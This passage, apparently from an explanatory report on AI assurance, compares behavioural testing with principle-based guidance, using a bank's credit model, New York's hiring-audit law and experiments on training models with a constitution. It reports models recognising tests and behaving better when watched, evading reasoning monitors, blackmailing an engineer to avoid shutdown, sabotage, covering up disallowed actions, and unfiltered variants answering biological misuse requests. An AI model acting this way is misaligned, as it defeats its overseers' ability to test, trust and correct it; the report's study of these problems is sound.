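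Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results from its software tools were fabricated, and a model that thinks nothing is real may do things it otherwise wouldn't. But Mythos 5 had decided, on poor evidence, that its real targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

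OpenAI's models show a similar trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Test recognition weakens the evidence from every behavioural test that a model passes. As explained earlier, 300 runs without a failure normally put the failure rate below about 1%. Suppose the model recognised the test in 270 of those runs and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 30 runs are evidence about ordinary use, and they put the failure rate below only 9.5%. Testers can't just count the runs in which the model mentions a test, because it may recognise one without saying so. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered that it was a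 test of alignment 45% of the time, although the question may have prompted some of those answers.

Asking a model what it would do cannot replace watching what it does. When asked during replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 often said that going ahead would harm a real person. But when researchers instead let it continue the task from the same point, it went ahead. A bank that asks its language model whether surnames affect its decisions should expect an equally unreliable answer.

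More realistic tests help, but it is hard to keep a model from recognizing them as tests. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. Deeper access to the model is more promising. Järviniemi and colleagues needed access to the models' full reasoning to measure their suspicion that they were being tested.

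Testers can also ask for versions with some safeguards switched off, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio did before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the outer filters rarely refused the requests in one test of biological misuse. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have missed the weakness.

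Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for patterns of activity that appear when the model recognises a test, suppress them, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model misbehaved more often in some of the experiments. The method is still imprecise because suppressing a pattern may also change other things about the model.

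### Independent testers and unmet duties

SecureBio could test those variants because OpenAI chose to provide them. A law can make independent testing compulsory, but New York City's experience shows that this may achieve little. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which applies to employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants.

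In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, who found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or has no tool that falls under it. The researchers called this "null compliance".

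The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported in an audit that the department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. One reason may be that three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

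The law already required auditors to be independent, but few people could tell which employers needed an audit, and applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists. Better auditors would not have solved this problem. A public register would help if every large employer had to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such tool. A missing entry would then be a violation that an inspector could find in minutes. Even then, an employer could publish a poor result and keep using the tool, because the law sets no pass mark.

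When an AI system is audited, the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. The standard remedy in other industries is *accreditation*, in which a recognised body checks that an assessor is competent and independent before anyone relies on its certificates. The body could, for example, forbid a firm to assess a system it helped to design. In November 2025 RAi UK found that AI auditing still lacked clear mechanisms for approving assessment organisations. It also found that audits were expensive and required expertise that smaller organisations often lack, so a strict duty to use accredited assessors could fall hardest on small lenders.

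The UK government had set out to build such a market two months earlier. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies that offer AI assurance, which together contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI came down. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of the market. The government promised to bring professional bodies together to write a code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, as groundwork for certifying them. It also promised an £11 million fund for new methods of assurance.

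These were first steps towards qualified assessors, and none requires a company to hire one. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, ended in 2026, so carrying it out now depends on its successor. A British bank that wants an outside opinion on its credit model still has to judge for itself whether the assessor is competent.

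## How does testing differ from giving designers principles to follow?

A bank building a credit model can start testing only once it has data or a model, and by then it has made many of the decisions that shape the result. *Principle-based guidance* is meant to influence those earlier decisions. It states values such as fairness or human oversight and leaves designers to judge what each value requires in their project. Most guidance also includes some advice on what to measure, so the difference from testing is one of degree.

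### From general values to a checklist

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five non-binding principles for trustworthy AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. Under them, developers should respect equality and privacy throughout a system's life, with safeguards that suit the context, but the principles include no method for choosing those safeguards. More than 40 governments have endorsed them. Getting that many to agree would have been much harder if the text had set specific limits, such as a maximum gap in approval rates between two groups.

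*A Design Framework for operationalizing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Moreno-Sánchez, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) adapts such principles to healthcare. The framework is for developers who have not yet begun to design a medical system. It explains what each of the EU expert group's seven requirements means for clinicians, patients, healthcare providers and regulators at different stages of care, from screening to treatment. It also specifies what to measure for each principle, using heart disease as an example.

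One of its recommendations is that patients should be able to choose between an AI system's decision and a medical expert's. A hospital that follows this recommendation has to keep an expert available, which affects staffing and cost from the start. Testing the model's accuracy would not show that an expert is needed.

*Trustworthy & Responsible AI*, a guideline from the German digital industry association Bitkom, grew out of a workshop in February 2026. It gives advice on security, safety, fairness and explainability for each stage of a system's life. Some of the advice is technical, such as recording where data came from, and some is organisational, such as naming who handles complaints and letting employees opt out of using the system. Bitkom sees "no universally correct solution" to the choice between demographic parity and equal opportunity, and recommends that companies choose deliberately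 and document the choice.

ALTAI, the checklist the EU expert group published in 2020, falls between guidance and testing. It turns the seven requirements into questions for the developer. The fairness questions, for example, cover whether the team has a procedure for avoiding bias in the input data, considered more than one definition of fairness, consulted the people affected, and measures fairness by the definition it chose. An online version converts the answers into a chart and a list of recommendations.

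The questions are the same for everyone, as in a test, but the developer answers them and no tolerance is set for the results. A bank that measures its equal-opportunity gap every month can truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether it measures the gap, even if the gap is 30 percentage points.

### May the credit model use postcodes?

Suppose the bank's designers want to give the credit model each applicant's postcode. They could use the OECD principles to argue for or against this. If people in group B live mostly in certain districts, the model could treat them worse even if their group isn't one of its inputs. But local unemployment affects whether people can repay, and a loan that ends in default harms the borrower too. A designer who had never thought about postcodes might not notice that there was a decision to make.

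The medical framework is a little more definite. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues want developers to anticipate and eliminate discrimination based on sensitive features unrelated to the medical problem. In lending, this would rule out using postcodes unless they are related to the ability to repay. Postcodes probably do correlate with ability to repay, so the designers would still have to decide what kind of relation justifies using them.

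Bitkom's table of biases includes this case, in which a credit model uses postcodes that indirectly capture ethnicity, and loan approvals become biased. It classifies this as *omitted variable bias*, which arises when an input stands in for facts the model doesn't receive. The remedies include better inputs, a review of possible stand-ins, and causal reasoning. The bank would therefore ask what the postcode stands in for. If that is job security, the bank could ask applicants about their employment contracts and leave the postcode out. But the guideline sets no limit on how closely an input may track ethnicity.

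ALTAI would make the bank write down its procedure against bias and its definition of fairness. The bank could give the same answers whether or not its model used postcodes.

To test the question, the bank would train a second version without postcodes and run both on the same 2,000 applicants. The results might look like this (the figures in the right-hand column are made up):

| | With postcodes | Without postcodes |
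|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved, among people who would repay | 90% | 89% |
| Group B: approved, among people who would repay | 80% | 84% |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 10 points | 5 points |
| Correct decisions | 1,660 | 1,654 |

Leaving out postcodes halves the gap to 5 points, which just meets the bank's tolerance, but the model makes six fewer correct decisions. That result is more useful than further discussion of what fairness means. However, a model that kept the postcodes might also pass. If reweighting the training data cut the gap to 4 points, the model would meet the tolerance while still refusing some people because their neighbours had defaulted. Someone who objects to that is objecting on principle, and a limit on the gap between groups doesn't address that objection.

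| | Principles | ALTAI | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they act | Before and during design | During design and later reviews | Once there are data or a model |
| What they produce | Design decisions, ideally with reasons | Answers, and a list of weak points | A measurement to compare with a tolerance |
| Who interprets them | The designers | The designers, guided by the questions | Whoever chooses the metric and tolerance |
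| Conflicts between requirements | The designers weigh them | The developer documents the trade-off | The results show how large the conflict is |
| Typical failure | Almost any decision fits the wording | A true "yes" about a weak practice | A good score on the wrong metric |

### Are principles enough?

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. He counted at least 84 initiatives that had published principles, and many of these principles resembled the traditional ones of medical ethics. But medicine, he argued, has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient loyalty. They have a long professional tradition of working out what good conduct requires. They have proven methods for applying principles to cases. And a doctor who violates the principles can lose the right to practise.

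The bank's developers, by contrast, work for the bank and may never meet an applicant. If they build an unfair model, no professional body can stop them from building another. Mittelstadt also warned that agreement on a word such as fairness can hide deep disagreement. The bank and a refused applicant may both want fair lending but judge it by different metrics.

In their medical framework, Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues propose the Hippocratic oath as a model for medical AI and argue that such systems should meet the same ethical standard as doctors. If Mittelstadt is right, the oath does little without the licensing and liability that accompany it. He recommended considering licences for developers of high-risk systems, which would address this weakness more directly than another statement of values.

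Jessica Morley and colleagues described a related gap between the "what" of AI ethics and the "how". In a review first published in 2019, they sorted more than 100 tools and methods by ethical principle and stage of development. The tools were concentrated on explaining a model's results after training, and many were hard to use without further help. Developers who wanted to follow the principles often had no practical way to do so. The situation has improved since then, as the postcode entry in Bitkom's table shows, but in 2025 Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues still wrote that most guidelines were hard to put into practice because they were too abstract.

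Defenders of principles can answer that people need principles to choose a test. Nobody can learn from measurement alone that equal treatment matters, or that a bank should compare groups A and B rather than people with odd and even house numbers. Principles also cover cases that the people who wrote a test did not foresee.

Amsterdam's welfare model partly supports this defence. The city wanted no bias against vulnerable groups, and that aim plainly covered full-time parents, though its tests left them out. The Participation Council also objected on principle that scoring every applicant was disproportionate, a concern that no fairness metric expressed. But nobody at the city checked the results for parents, even though they had the right principle. People can apply a principle to an unforeseen case only once they notice the case.

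### When a precise rule is better than an open standard

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a *rule*, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a *standard*. (This legal term is unrelated to the technical standards that CEN and CENELEC write.) In 1992, the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow explained the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act. They leave much of that work for a standard until later, when a driver has to judge what speed is reasonable and a court has to decide whether the driver was right.

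A rule therefore costs more to write and less to apply, so it pays off when many people face the same question. Let R and S be the costs of writing a rule and a standard, and r and s the costs of applying each of them once. The rule is cheaper if the number of applications exceeds

n = (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose it costs €600,000 to write a good rule about postcodes in lending and €50,000 to write a general ban on unfair inputs. Each lender then spends €2,000 checking that it follows the rule, or €13,000 on lawyers and statisticians to interpret the ban. The rule costs €550,000 more to write but saves each lender €11,000, so it breaks even at 50 lenders. With 500 lenders, it would save nearly €5 million. A special rule for an unusual application, such as the art installation that detects visitors' emotions, would probably never pay for itself.

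Whichever approach costs less, precise limits are safer where the harm is well understood and the developer has a motive to be lenient. Under an open standard, a lender that can't afford good advice has to guess what is required, and a lender that profits from using postcodes has reason to guess in its own favour. Open standards are safer for new kinds of system, because a company can obey a precise rule and still cause a harm its writers didn't foresee.

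Precise statements also go out of date more easily. Bitkom's guideline gives August 2026 as the deadline for full compliance with the AI Act, but in July the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The guideline's advice on stand-ins for ethnicity still applies.

A precise rule can include exceptions, because Kaplow distinguished a law's precision from its complexity. A rule on postcodes could, for example, let a mortgage lender use them to assess flood risk. A regulator also does not have to write every rule. In Kaplow's terms, a bank turns an open standard into a rule for itself when it sets its own metric and tolerance under the Fraunhofer catalogue or the draft European standard on bias.

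### Does a code of ethics change developers' decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes an experiment on principles for programmers. The ACM is a professional association for computing, and its code is meant as a basis for ethical decisions. In the experiment, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas about matters such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

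All participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals.

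One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. Of the professional developers who saw the code, 21 of 49 were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not. The code therefore offered little protection in this case.

The experiment doesn't show that codes have no effect. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, the margin of error on a difference between them can reach 19 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten. The largest difference concerned intellectual property, where 71% of the professionals who saw the code and 50% of the others chose the same action. This would look significant on its own, but one such result is to be expected by chance in 22 comparisons.

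The comparison group had also received a reminder about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code added to a reminder. Participants said what they intended to do, which may differ from what people do at work. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no significant effect.

A known case may have influenced the students more than the code did. Nineteen of them mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of those 19 was willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 were. McNamara and colleagues suggest that helping developers connect their own decisions with notorious examples might work better than a code. That is plausible, but knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, so the students who remembered it may already have cared more about such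 things.

### Teaching principles to a model

Developers of language models face a similar question when they train a model to behave well. They can show it only examples of the right action, or also teach it why the action is right. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a *constitution*, a document describing how Claude should behave. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), an earlier constitution relied on explicit principles and guardrails rather than on judgment about each situation.

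Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut the model down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training this out. Their test combined three temptations: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time before the additional training. They measured the training data in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes:

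| What the model learned from | Amount of data | Gave in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of these reasoned examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

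The last result is the most surprising, because in those conversations a human user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The set of conversations was about 1/28 the size of the large set of test-like examples. The result depended on the quality of the advice. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the model still gave in 19% of the time.

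Another disadvantage of training on examples like the test was that it did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, automated assessment covering many kinds of it. The model trained on advice scored best overall on that assessment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on test-like cases is risky because it can improve the score and make the remaining problem harder to detect. A bank that adjusts its model until it passes one fairness test runs the same risk.

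Training a model on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later training that rewarded good behaviour.

These results favour teaching reasons, but examples still help. The advice conversations are themselves examples that include reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues found that combining principles and demonstrations worked best. The researchers work mainly with one company's small and medium-sized models, test a limited set of situations, and acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. After training on the constitution, a model gave different answers depending on whether a question was about Claude's beliefs or its own, so it had not fully taken on the character described in its training text.

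Later work gives more reason for caution. In December, Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had shown notable unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits against real people and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. OpenAI had reported broad improvements from rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced its main results on one open model but got much weaker effects on others. They suspect their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

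The developers in the ACM experiment read a code once, while Claude trained on thousands of examples of one being applied, so the results are compatible. They suggest that a bank should not expect much from sending its designers a list of values. Worked lending cases that give the reasons for each decision would probably help more, although none of these studies tested that on people.

### How developers combine the two

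Few organisations rely on only one approach. Anthropic uses principles to train its models and separate tests to check the result. The bank can do something similar by having one team design the model and another choose the final test cases.

Testing can also correct bad guidance. Bitkom recommends explicitly telling language models to avoid stereotypes, as a practical way to reduce bias that remains after training. In the mortgage experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, one instruction of this kind more than halved the gap between neighbourhoods for a model, but another instruction widened it. A bank that followed the advice without measuring the effect could unintentionally make its system less fair.

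For postcodes, the bank could start with the principle that it should not penalise applicants for facts about their neighbours. The designers would then list every input that might have this effect, including how long someone has lived at an address, and write down why the model needs it. Next they would choose a metric and a tolerance, and the second team would compare versions of the model with and without each doubtful input. If an input made little difference to accuracy, the bank would have to remove it. If it made a large difference, the bank would look for a more direct measure of the same thing, such as the type of employment contract.

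Some cases will still be too rare to test statistically. Suppose the model rejects a woman's application because her postcode and recent move suggest she lives in a shelter for victims of domestic violence. The bank may see only five such applicants a year, too few to measure a gap reliably. It can still recognise that the refusal violates its principle, reconsider her application without the address, and add the case to those it checks before every update.
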